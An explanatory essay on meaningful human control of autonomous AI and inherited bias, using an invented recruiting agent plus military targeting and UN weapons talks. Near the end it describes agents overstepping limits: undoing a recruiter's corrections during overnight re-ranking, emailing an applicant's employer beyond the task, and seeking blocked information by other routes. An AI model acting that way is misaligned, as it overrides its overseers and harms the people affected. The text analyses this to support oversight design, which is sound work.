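# Meaningful human control of autonomous AI and the problem of inherited bias

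## What do human control, inherited bias and reflexive practice mean?

An autonomous system chooses and carries out steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. Meaningful human control lets human reasons shape what such a system does and leaves some person answerable for it. The phrase comes from arms control. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace it to a 2013 report on British weapons by the non-governmental organisation Article 36, and by 2014 it had become a central theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Scholars have since applied it to cars, medicine and courts. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it two conditions, tracking and tracing, but no definition is generally accepted. Liu and Xu argue that people must understand how the system reaches its decisions, be able to intervene effectively, and carry a responsibility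 that others can trace back to them, so the right to operate a machine is not enough.

A second body of work concerns bias. Developers build many AI systems from records of past human behaviour, and those records reflect the habits of the people who made them. Some researchers therefore argue that developers and users should examine their own assumptions, a practice social scientists call reflexivity, as well as the software.

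### A recruiting agent under three arrangements

In an invented example, a company advertises for a customer-service team leader and receives 400 applications. It uses an AI agent, which is software that uses an AI model to take actions as well as produce text. The agent reads and ranks the applications, rejects 300 and books interviews with the top 12 applicants, though a recruiter can step in.

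Real recruiting software is close to this. Onrec's *AI agents are entering recruitment. Where should human judgement begin?* (2026), a trade press article, describes a recruiter who gives an AI tool a brief and gets back a shortlist. The same system may also prepare messages to candidates or organise the next step. In *When AI should—and shouldn’t—handle hiring*, Mills (2026) reports that Thomas Ioele, who runs the staffing company TalentBridge, would let AI screen and organise candidates but leave recruiters responsible for judging motivation, fit and long-term potential. How much responsibility recruiters actually have depends on how the company sets up the work.

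Under case-by-case approval, the agent recommends whom to interview or reject, and the recruiter must agree before either happens. Such an agent is barely autonomous, though it still chooses the order in which the recruiter sees the files. Under monitoring, the agent acts immediately, and the recruiter watches and can stop it or reverse a decision. Under goal-setting, the recruiter writes the brief and the limits (12 interviews by Friday, nobody without a work permit), and the agent does the rest without anyone looking at individual applications.

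Military writers describe similar arrangements as having a human in, on or out of the loop. In *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, Human Rights Watch used "in the loop" for robots that fire only on a human command, "on the loop" for robots that fire under the oversight of an operator who can override them, and "out of the loop" for robots that select targets and fire with no human input. In *The End of the Loop*, a law article on the US Department of Defense, DiNapoli (2026) describes current usage in much the same way and acknowledges that such a simple picture is appealing.

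The meanings of these labels vary. Anderson and Fort (2022), in *Human Where?*, traced them back to work on missile fire control in the 1950s. Engineers there treated the human as an unpredictable component whose behaviour should ideally be "no more complex than that of a simple amplifier". Anderson and Fort count ten meanings that "human in the loop" has had since, from training an algorithm to being involved in any way at all. *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), by the European Commission's expert group, adds "human-in-command", the power to oversee a system's whole activity and to decide when and how to use it. A recruiter who only sets goals is out of the loop for each application, but the company may still be in command if it can restrict the agent or switch it off.

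Which of the three arrangements applies is a matter of choice, since the same recruiting software could run under any of them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and separates this from capability. A crude agent that runs unattended on a simple task has more autonomy than a very capable one that must consult its user before every action.

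The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risks of agents that organisations build for themselves, traces finer scales of autonomy to the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea work. For today's agents it adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The name "approver" can mislead, because this user approves actions only in specified risky situations. The role belongs to the second-highest level of autonomy and has little in common with case-by-case approval.

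No arrangement guarantees that the person has influence. A recruiter who approves 400 recommendations in four hours has 36 seconds for each. This is nominal control, in which a person formally decides but has no real effect on the outcome. Human Rights Watch likewise classed weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous where the supervision was too limited to count. It cited Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured such weapons but warned against an operator who was "merely a rubber stamp".

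Monitoring can fail less obviously when the recruiter's screen shows only the shortlist and hides the 300 rejections. Onrec therefore advises employers to check a sample of the candidates the system did not select. Software can also undo a correction. For example, the recruiter might move an applicant up the list, and the agent might move the applicant down again when it re-ranks the files overnight. Liu and Xu hold that a design that blocks human decisions in this way defeats the purpose of having a human there.

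### Inherited bias, random error and statistical bias

Inherited bias is a systematic and unjustified difference in how a system treats groups, acquired from its data or its designers' choices. Suppose the developers of the recruiting agent trained it on ten years of the company's hiring decisions. Managers in those years passed over people with career gaps, and more women than men had such gaps. The agent learns to score a gap as a weakness. Nobody wrote a rule about women, and the managers may not have had women in mind. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that an institution can disadvantage a group without conscious prejudice, simply because the majority follows existing rules.

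The same publication uses the term "inherited bias" more narrowly, to mean bias that passes from one machine-learning system to another that uses the first one's output as input. If the recruiting agent used a personality score from another company's model, any bias in that score would be inherited in the NIST sense. Bias from the hiring records, the more familiar source of trouble, would be inherited only in the broader sense, which covers both.

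Random errors don't consistently favour one group. Suppose the agent misreads the dates on one CV in twenty, whoever sent it. This harms about 20 of the 400 applicants, some of them badly, but it affects men and women at roughly the same rate, and the errors balance out between the groups over many vacancies. The low score for career gaps doesn't balance out because the agent applies it in every vacancy, and the pattern becomes clearer with more applications.

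Statistical bias is harder to distinguish from inherited bias, because the two often occur together. In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, Danks and London (2017) use "bias" in an old, neutral sense to mean deviation from a standard. An estimate is statistically biased if it deviates from a statistical standard, such as the true value in a population, and a judgement is morally biased if it deviates from a moral norm. The same system can be biased by one standard and not by another. They imagine a self-driving car trained only on the streets of Pittsburgh. It may have no statistical bias as a model of driving in Pittsburgh, but it has a lot as a model of driving in the United States.

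Statistics alone cannot show whether a disparity is unjust. Danks and London cite American figures in which women made up 7.8 per cent of aerospace engineers and 97 per cent of speech and language pathologists. Both figures differ from women's share of the population. Whether either disparity is unjust depends on how it arose and on what a fair distribution would be.

In the recruiting example, an agent can have either kind of bias without the other. An agent that predicts perfectly whom the old managers would have hired has no statistical bias relative to the company's records, but it reproduces the managers' treatment of women exactly. If the developers stop it from using career gaps, it will predict those past decisions less well but may treat applicants more fairly. Danks and London approve of accepting a statistical bias to avoid a moral one, for example by withholding information from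 a system or by training a healthcare system on data that reflect the population as it ought to be.

In *Fuck the Algorithm*, Stinson (2025) responds to the disputed claim that algorithms themselves cannot be biased, partly by explaining how statistical bias can result in morally important bias. For instance, an agent that has little data on people returning from a career break may misjudge them for that reason alone.

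### Reflexive practice

In reflexive practice, developers or users regularly examine how their own assumptions, position and interests shape a system, then change their work in response. The practice comes from qualitative social research, where much of the evidence depends on what the researcher notices and records. An ethnographer, for example, spends time with a group of people and writes down what seems worth noticing, but another ethnographer might notice something else. According to *Ten tips for conducting focused ethnography in medical education research*, ethnographers came to recognise during the 1980s that their own cultural, economic and historical position affected their encounters in the field and what they later wrote. Reflexivity then became a key part of the method.

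Positionality is the social and intellectual standpoint from which a person, dataset or model represents the world. Ten years of a company's hiring records, for example, represent the labour market as its managers saw it. Michelle Jamieson, Gisela Govaart and Madeleine Pownall describe positionality as what researchers know and believe, and reflexivity as "what we do with this knowledge". OHSU (2024), a health sciences university in Oregon, reproduces their line in a slide presentation.

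Quantitative researchers took up reflexivity later. Jamieson, Govaart and Pownall (2023), themselves quantitative researchers, write in *Reflexivity in quantitative research* that their field had stayed largely detached from it, and they argue that it would make people think harder about every step of a study. One reason for the delay, according to The Turing Way, an online handbook for data science, is that scientific training encourages people to see data as neutral. The handbook gives ordinary examples of how a researcher's standpoint can influence the work, such as choosing training data without considering whom the data represent, or deciding how to express a social concept as a number.

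In ethnography and other qualitative research, many researchers no longer try to remove their standpoint and treat it as a resource that belongs in the findings. When software developers adopt the practice, however, knowing their standpoint does not help a rejected applicant unless the ranking also changes. The definition therefore ends with changes to the work, and a written statement of who the developers are would not satisfy it.

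The Alan Turing Institute's *Reflect on Purpose, Positionality and Power*, a guide for people who build AI systems, shows what the examination might involve. Team members consider how their background, education and institution advantage or disadvantage them, and how this shapes their ability to identify the people a project will affect. They also ask what interest they have in collecting the data, whether the affected communities share it, and who else has power over the project. The institute does not treat a standpoint as a defect in itself. A developer who once returned to work after years of caring for a parent might question the score for career gaps before anyone else. The guide calls this examination inward-facing reflection and pairs it with outward-facing work, such as consulting affected people and assessing a system's impact.

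A technical bias test is different. A simple example is the four-fifths rule from American employment law. Schwartz and colleagues explain that federal agencies generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Suppose 200 men and 200 women applied to the invented company, and the agent rejected all but 60 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 30 per cent for men and 20 per cent for women. The women's rate is about 0.67 of the men's, which is below 0.8, so the agent fails the test.

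Anyone with the figures can repeat that calculation, and it does not depend on the developers being honest with themselves. But it does not show whether career gaps caused the difference, or whether past hiring was a sensible model of a good employee. It can also miss individuals whom group averages don't describe. Schwartz and colleagues give the example of an assessment that may screen out a disabled person because of an impairment, even though the groups perform equally well overall. Reflexive practice could address such problems because it examines the choices that came before the figures. However, it has no pass mark, and a team could work through every question sincerely and leave the ranking unchanged.

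### The person who steps in

One question is whether people can keep real control of systems that act on their own, and the other is whether developers and users can counter inherited bias by examining their own assumptions. The two are connected because the person in control is not a neutral check on the machine. Danks and London find bias in autonomous systems especially worrying because there may be no human in the loop to detect it and compensate. Their concern assumes that a human in the loop could do so.

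People misuse machine advice in characteristic ways. Automation bias is the tendency to accept it without enough scrutiny, as when the recruiter sees a low score and never opens the file. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to disregard it even when following it would give better results, as when the recruiter catches one absurd ranking and relies on instinct for the rest. People may also take the advice selectively, when it matches the beliefs and stereotypes they already hold, which Schwartz and colleagues list as "selective adherence".

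A recruiter with full power to overrule the agent may still leave its bias in place. For example, a recruiter who sat on the company's hiring panels for the past ten years may see the agent's low scores for career gaps as common sense, because the agent learned from those panels and they share the same bias. A colleague may notice the problem and move the affected applicants up, but distrust foreign degrees and move other applicants down, replacing one bias with another. In both cases the company formally has human control, but the decisions are still biased.

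Self-examination is one proposed remedy, but Schwartz and colleagues write that human biases are mostly implicit, so "simply increasing awareness of bias does not ensure control over it". They base this on general research on human judgement, not on a trial of reflexive practice, which requires a change to the work as well as awareness. The warning applies to the recruiter as much as to the developer. Experimenters can measure how often overseers correct a biased system or go along with it, and whether a recruiter who has examined their own assumptions ranks the applicants differently.

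## What makes human control meaningful?

Article 36, the campaign group that introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, wanted international law to require such control over every individual attack. In *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024) find two premises behind this demand. The first is that letting a machine apply force without human control is ethically and legally troubling, and the second is that some kinds of human control are inadequate. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes gave the standard example of inadequate control in a 2016 briefing paper for the group. A person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates a target, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", has no substantive control.

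Governments preferred the phrase "meaningful human control" to calls for a ban. Abbink and colleagues suggest this was because it left room for some autonomy in weapons, people without technical training could understand it, and delegates could use it without first agreeing on what autonomy or AI meant. All of these advantages come from what the phrase leaves unspecified, but an engineer who has to build a controllable weapon or recruiting agent needs to know which designs it rules out.

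### The responsibility gap

The phrase was also a response to worries about "responsibility gaps", cases where a system causes harm and it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced that term in a 2004 paper about machines that learn. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person can predict and control what it does. But a machine that keeps learning in use changes its own behaviour, and its maker may eventually be unable to predict it. Matthias concluded that blaming the maker would then be unfair, although no one else is obviously to blame.

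Robert Sparrow applied the problem to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous weapon doing something that would normally be a war crime. The programmers may have warned the army about its limits, and they could not foresee every choice made by a system built to choose for itself. The commanding officer ordered its use but did not pick the victims. Punishing the machine would be pointless. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone who can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

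The recruiting agent from the previous section could leave a similar gap. Suppose a woman complains that the agent rejected her because of a career gap. The developers reply that they trained it on the company's own records. The recruiter never opened her file. The agent learned to mark down career gaps from managers' old decisions, but those managers made no decision about her.

Some philosophers, including Daniel Tigard, deny that technology creates responsibility gaps. Herman Veluwenkamp distinguishes the worry that nobody is responsible from the worry that somebody is but nobody can find out who. People often confuse the two. Large teams and opaque software easily produce the second problem. The developer who chose the training records may be plainly at fault, but the rejected applicant may have no way to find out. Veluwenkamp thinks an account of meaningful human control has to address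 both worries.

### Guidance control

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the most developed account, which is taken from the philosophy of free will. Philosophers disagree about whether people can be responsible for actions that have causes beyond their control, such as genes or upbringing. Compatibilists think they can. Libertarians think responsibility requires a special human power to escape such causes, and sceptics think that nobody has that power and that nobody is ever responsible.

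Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on compatibilism because it suits their problem, without trying to settle the dispute. If responsibility depended on a power that only humans have, handing a decision to a machine might be enough to end that responsibility, and if nobody were ever responsible for anything, human control would have no responsibility to preserve.

Their model is the theory of "guidance control" that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set out in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), which holds that a person is responsible for an action if the mechanism that produced it meets two requirements. The first is that the mechanism must be moderately responsive to reasons. This means that in a wide enough range of circumstances, it would lead the person to recognise a strong reason to act differently and to act on it. A mechanism fails this requirement if, for example, a person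 with agoraphobia sees someone in the street who needs help and knows that helping is right, but is still unable to go outside.

The mechanism behind a decision must also be the person's own. People make it their own by recognising that their decisions affect the world and that others may react to them morally as a result. Someone who decides an important matter by tossing a coin has knowingly adopted a random method, so they cannot blame the coin for the outcome. A brainwashed person does not meet this requirement because someone else's reasons guide their behaviour.

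Fischer and Ravizza were thinking of mechanisms inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to machines. In their view, a commander who launches an autonomous weapon acts through it, so the weapon is part of the mechanism that produces the act. They call their version of responsiveness to reasons the tracking condition and their version of ownership the tracing condition, and hold that a system must meet both to be under meaningful human control.

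### Tracking

The tracking condition requires that a system's behaviour respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts. The word comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a true belief is knowledge only if the person would not have held it had it been false, and would still have held it in other situations where it was true. Applied to a weapon's sensors and the possible presence of children at a target, this gives two conditionals:

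- If children were present, the system would indicate that they were.
- If no children were present, the system would not indicate that they were.

Both depend on what would happen in other circumstances, so a good record is not enough to establish them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies and sorted new pictures correctly. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the classifier was responding to the snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

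The condition requires a system to respond to human moral reasons as well as to facts. If a commander's moral reasons for an attack changed, the system's behaviour should change too. The reasons can belong to designers or lawmakers as well as to the person at the controls. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect a self-driving car to follow society's traffic rules rather than an individual driver's eccentric reading of them. By the same logic, an AI recruiting agent that ignored a recruiter's prejudice could be under better control than one that obeyed it.

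For the recruiting agent, the central fact is whether an applicant can lead a customer-service team. Testers could change the dates on a real application to remove the career gap, leave everything else the same and rerun the ranking. If the applicant rises a hundred places, the agent is responding to the gap, just as the classifier responded to snow.

The company could test the moral half as well. Suppose its managers decide that time spent caring for relatives must not count against anyone, and the recruiter writes this into the brief. If the ranking stays the same, the agent does not track the company's reasons, even if the recruiter supervises it closely.

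A system may be under meaningful human control in one setting but not in another. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a car unable to deal safely with cyclists could still be under such control on a road with separate lanes. The recruiting company could likewise confine its agent to a task where little can go wrong, such as checking that applications are complete.

### Tracing

The tracing condition requires that an outcome can be traced to at least one person who understood the system and their own responsibility for it. Philosophers use the idea to explain why a drunk driver is to blame for a crash. The driver was incapable of acting responsibly at the wheel, but responsibility traces back to the choice to drink before driving. If someone else had secretly drugged the driver's tea, responsibility would trace to that person instead.

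The actions of a complex machine may be traceable to many people. For example, a pilot depends on a collision-avoidance system that engineers designed and inspectors approved. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think the pilot has a duty to check beforehand, or have others check, that the system will allow the right action in an emergency. The designers have a matching duty not to make that check impossible or unduly difficult.

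At least one person must know what the system can do and understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for it. An organisation can fail this test even if nobody in it is careless. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example, the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. This creates a responsibility gap, because no one has both the technical knowledge and the sense of responsibility.

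The recruiting company could easily split knowledge of the scores and responsibility for the rejections between two people. A developer might know that the scores reflect ten years of managers' decisions, while the recruiter who signs the rejections believes that they measure ability. To fix this, the company would have to teach the recruiter what the scores reflect, or make someone who already knows answerable for the rejections. Putting the recruiter's name on a form would not be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want such a person in place mainly so that someone is able and motivated to prevent harm, and only partly so that there is someone to blame afterwards.

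Both conditions can go unmet even when a person has to press a button. Suppose the recruiter must click "confirm" before each rejection, and does so whenever the agent marks a file in red. The click causes the rejection, but the recruiter would have clicked whatever the file contained, so the click doesn't make the process respond to facts or reasons. The process tracks them only if the agent does. The recruiter also doesn't know why the file was marked and thinks of the decision as the machine's, so the outcome doesn't trace to the recruiter. It might still trace to a manager who understood this arrangement and chose it.

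Conversely, someone far from the action may have control. Roorda argues that commanders who properly follow NATO's targeting procedures can keep control without an operator present at the moment of attack, because they would use an autonomous weapon only where it will behave as they intend. The critics Peter Asaro and Mary Ellen O'Connell, by contrast, hold that a person must decide on each attack close to the time it happens.

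Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control does not require closeness in space or time, but they doubt that real commanders can do what the procedures assume. Before each use, a commander would have to judge how accurate the weapon is, whether it can comply with the law in that place, how easily an enemy could tamper with its software and how well its operators were trained. They concluded in 2018 that the robots of the time would be out of control if they started attacks unsupervised on a chaotic battlefield, but that future weapons might not be.

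### Four properties to design for

The two conditions define a goal for designers but provide much less guidance on how to reach it. In *Meaningful human control*, Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023) therefore proposed four properties that engineers can build towards, using automated vehicles and AI-based hiring as examples. The right-hand column below applies each property to the invented company.

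| Property | What it could mean for the recruiting agent |
|---|---|
| People explicitly define the morally loaded situations in which the system may operate | The agent ranks ordinary applications but passes any that mention a disability to a recruiter |
| The people and the AI have appropriate and compatible representations of the task and of each other | The recruiter knows that the score predicts what past managers would have decided |
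| A person's responsibility is in proportion to their ability and authority to control the system | A recruiter who answers for the shortlist has the time to read files and the power to change the ranking |
| Explicit links connect the AI's actions to people who are aware of their moral responsibility | The record of each rejection names the person who set the criteria, and that person knows it |

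The requirement of proportion guards against an organisation blaming a junior employee for a system that the employee has no power to change. A recruiter who has 36 seconds for each file cannot fairly be held fully responsible for 300 rejections. The company can either give the recruiter more time or accept that whoever set the pace is responsible.

### Which reasons should a system track?

Veluwenkamp argues that the tracking condition is ambiguous, because "reasons" can be normative or motivating. A normative reason is a consideration that actually counts in favour of an action. A motivating reason is what moves a person to act, usually a belief together with a desire. Someone who wrongly believes that it will rain has a motivating reason to carry an umbrella, but no normative one. Researchers who have tried to apply the framework often write about systems that track people's intentions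 and plans, which are close to motivating reasons.

Veluwenkamp thinks this is a mistake, and his argument goes back to the theory of guidance control. Fischer and Ravizza wanted to explain why a drug addict with an irresistible craving is not in control. The addict wants the high and believes the drug will provide it, so the addict has motivating reasons but cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping. If responding to motivating reasons were enough for control, the addict would be in control, and the theory would fail in the cases that inspired it.

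The difference between motivating and normative reasons matters for the recruiting agent. Suppose the recruiter sincerely believes that a career gap shows a lack of commitment. An agent that gives candidates with gaps lower scores then follows the recruiter's motivating reasons. But if gaps are in fact unrelated to the ability to lead a team, there is no normative reason for the lower scores, and the agent fails the tracking condition on Veluwenkamp's reading.

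His reading also poses a problem for one of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's examples. They imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway. In their view, the weapon satisfies both conditions because it responds to the commander's reasons, wrong as they are, and the attack can be traced to the commander. They conclude that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals, which would mean that a controlled system could also discriminate. But it is hard to see how a weapon that serves an unlawful purpose could track normative reasons, because it hardly responds to the considerations that really count.

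Veluwenkamp raises another problem with using tracking to decide who is responsible. Some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, hold that a moral reason for one person is a reason for everyone. If so, the recruiter and the developer have the same moral reasons, and knowing which reasons the agent tracks cannot show which of them is responsible for it. Defenders of the account could reject those theories or return to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp prefers to leave responsibility entirely to the tracing condition. This seems the best repair, partly because it also handles the unlawful attack. The weapon did not track any reasons it should have tracked, but the attack still traces to a commander who knew exactly what would happen.

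### Vagueness, degrees and the missing stop button

Critics can fairly complain that the word "relevant" leaves too much undecided. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want a system's responsiveness to be demonstrable and verifiable, but they concede that people who agree on the tracking condition may disagree about whether a given system meets it, because they disagree about which norms apply. Once the company has said whose reasons count and what they are, it can still check a good deal by altering the dates on applications, changing the brief, or asking recruiters what they think the score means. These tests cannot show that the company chose the right reasons, and a certificate of meaningful human control would be worth little if it chose the wrong ones.

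The tracing condition has a similar problem with opaque software. Abbink and colleagues note that many systems based on neural networks are hard even for their designers to understand fully. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask only for an understanding of the system's capabilities and possible effects; few current systems would pass if someone had to explain how each output came about. Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of campaign groups, similarly told diplomats in March that users' "functional understanding" of a weapon is a key component of meaningful human control. A recruiter can know that an agent marks down career gaps without knowing which of its calculations cause this. But someone has to have found this flaw by testing before anyone can accept responsibility for it in advance.

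Both conditions also come in degrees. Fischer and Ravizza required only moderate responsiveness, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that someone must set a threshold for reliability. They expect this threshold to vary with the setting. For example, a healthcare robot should respond more to a user's distress than a robot in a shop should. An organisation might exploit this by choosing a threshold that its system already meets.

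Control could still be a workable standard even though it comes in degrees, because courts regularly decide whether someone took reasonable care, which is also a matter of degree. Responsibility can be divided in proportion to control, as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose, but this helps less when the law must either permit or forbid a weapon. Someone must then decide how much control is enough, and the philosophical account provides no threshold.

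More troublingly, a system could satisfy both conditions even when nobody can stop it. For example, the recruiting agent might send all 300 rejections at two in the morning, or an army might fire a missile it cannot recall. Under this account, each system still seems to count as controlled if it responds to the right reasons and someone understood it and answers for it. Liu and Xu would disagree, because they include effective intervention in the meaning of control. The EU's AI Act also requires that overseers be able to interrupt high-risk systems.

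Defenders can reply that tracking covers changes in the situation. If a bus full of children reaches the target after launch, a missile that cannot respond fails the tracking condition in that situation. They can also reply that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven claim only that their conditions are necessary, so anyone can add the power to stop the system as a further condition.

These replies show that the account is compatible with a stop button, but not that it requires one. A system that adjusted to every relevant change by itself would not need one, but nobody can test every change beforehand, and a person who can intervene may catch some of what the tests missed. That person can also make things worse. Abbink and colleagues warn against overrating human control, and point out that a self-driving car cannot be drunk. The case for a stop button is strongest where the harm is irreversible,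 as with a military strike. It is weaker where a mistake can be corrected, as when a company wrongly rejects an applicant and can still apologise and offer an interview.

### A thousand targets in a day

Maven, a targeting system that the software company Palantir supplies to the US military, is a hard case for meaningful human control. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, it helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. At the time, Maven reportedly ran Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision. He also said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't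 know if Claude was used* (2026).

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. A single officer approving them all would have been in much the same position as the recruiter with 400 files. But a military staff can work in parallel. A hundred officers working twelve hours each would have had 72 minutes for each target. Planners may also have studied many of the targets long before the war, so that the final approval only confirmed earlier work.

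A slower rate would not prove that control was meaningful either. An officer who has a full hour but sees only a summary based on old images cannot discover that a building is now a school. The rate is therefore weak evidence unless we know how many people reviewed the targets, what they had done beforehand and what they could see. Amodei's statement leaves the same questions open, because a person can make the final decision even when control is only nominal.

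The tracking condition applies to the whole process, including the people and databases as well as the software. In the Minab case, meeting it depends on whether planners would have abandoned the target if they had known that children were there, and whether they had a reliable way of finding out. The tracing condition requires that someone involved in the decision knew how old the information was and how the system could go wrong, and accepted responsibility for the result.

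According to press reports citing US officials, the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Outdated intelligence would be a failure to track the facts, and it can kill people even when no AI is involved. Ignored warnings would mean that somebody understood the danger but this understanding did not affect the decision. These explanations are provisional because the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

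Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Even if the company is right, human control may have failed, because software can process an old record as designed and still present a school as a military target.

### The weapons negotiations

Diplomats have been trying to agree on rules under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 states parties and decides by consensus. In 2023 those states asked a Group of Governmental Experts, chaired by the Netherlands, to formulate elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, without deciding what kind of instrument it would be. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 were in favour, according to Automated Decision Research's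 *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

In their report, adopted on 4 September 2026, the experts characterise a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari calls this characterisation a mixed success. Earlier drafts covered only components functionally integrated with a weapon. The new wording requires only that components operate together, so it could extend to any networked sensor capable of contributing to an attack.

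The formula does not seem to cover Maven if a person approved each strike, however brief the approval. But the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the experts' draft from that December, still counted a weapon as autonomous if an operator had set the parameters of its targets in advance.

The experts' agreement did not lead to treaty negotiations. The United States, Russia, India and Israel were among the main opponents, according to a Geneva philanthropic group quoted in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). But on 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) treats the vote as evidence of broad support for international controls.

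In the CCW, however, a few objectors can block negotiations. The legal news service JURIST reports that on 21 November, opposition from powers including the United States and Russia stopped the convention's review conference from authorising treaty negotiations. The conference gave the experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument and left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. The Swiss government called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

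The ICRC still calls for "meaningful human control", but the experts' drafts have used other words. The wording under discussion in March 2026 was "context appropriate human judgment and control" (Al-Monitor, 2026). Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would accept that the right kind of control depends on context. In a legal text, though, a state could use the qualification to argue that very little control was appropriate in its own context.

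The United States objected to the word "control". In March it proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026). This wording shifts attention from the weapon to the commander's state of mind. A commander can judge carefully and in good faith that a weapon will spare civilians, and be wrong because the weapon responds to the wrong features of its surroundings. That case would satisfy the American wording but not the tracking condition. Kerstin Vignard of the UN's disarmament research institute made a related point in 2014, when she described "judgment" as more passive than "control".

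The experts settled on "control and human judgment". According to a UN transcript, Greece preferred the earlier word order but accepted the change on the understanding that humans exercise the control. Another UN transcript records Turkey's narrower reading, that the phrase creates no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and does not require constant direct control of a weapon at every phase of its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would agree that control need not be constant or direct, but their conditions would still require a great deal of the people who design the weapon and decide to use it.

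Human Rights Watch is less concerned with the label. Its January *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) treated "meaningful human control" and the draft's longer phrase as alternatives and asked for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack either. It also objected that the drafters had removed a requirement that the weapons' effects be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for using them. By August, the draft on which the ICRC (2026) commented included a similar requirement. Such rules would do more than the choice between "control" and "judgement" to let an outsider check whether a weapon tracks the facts and whether anyone understood it well enough to answer for it.

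## How can developers and users keep control of systems that act on their own?

The tracking and tracing conditions describe what control should achieve, but a company about to switch on a recruiting agent also needs settings, procedures and staff. It can limit the agent's access, require approval before certain steps, and keep the ability to interrupt the agent and undo its work. It can also record what the agent does, set rules for when it must ask, and give a named person the authority and time to act.

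Most of these controls depend first on the developer. A recruiter can press a stop button only if the developer built one, and can block a rejection only if the software waits for approval. In the table below, "user" means both the company and the recruiter.

| Means of control | What only the developer can provide | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on access | Permissions that the software enforces whatever the agent attempts | Give the agent only the files and accounts it needs |
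| Approval | A pause before the step, and a request that shows its consequences | Read the request and refuse it if necessary |
| Interrupting and undoing | A stop that leaves everything in a safe state, and actions that someone can reverse | Stop the agent, reverse its actions and keep backups |
| Activity logs | A complete record that the agent cannot change | Keep the record and read it |
| Rules for asking | Software that recognises when a rule applies | Decide which actions are too risky to go ahead unseen |
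| A named person | An honest account of what the system can and cannot do | Choose someone, train them and give them time and authority |

### Limits on access and permissions

Limits on access work even when nobody is watching. If the recruiting agent has no password for the payroll system, it cannot change anyone's salary. If it can write rejection letters but cannot send them, no applicant will receive one by mistake.

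Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an article about the company's coding agent, describes "sandboxes", closed-off environments where an agent can work without affecting anything outside. They are safe, but someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the internet breaks the isolation. Many people prefer convenience. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks altogether.

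*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that an agent can also respect every permission and still go beyond its task. The recruiting agent needs permission to send email to invite candidates to interviews. Suppose it also emails an applicant's current employer to ask for a reference, which reveals that the applicant is looking for another job. If the company using the agent, which never thought to forbid this, now blocks such emails, the agent may look for the same information elsewhere, because developers design agents to try another method when one is blocked. This is useful when only the method was the problem, but it makes things worse if the agent should not have been seeking the information at all.

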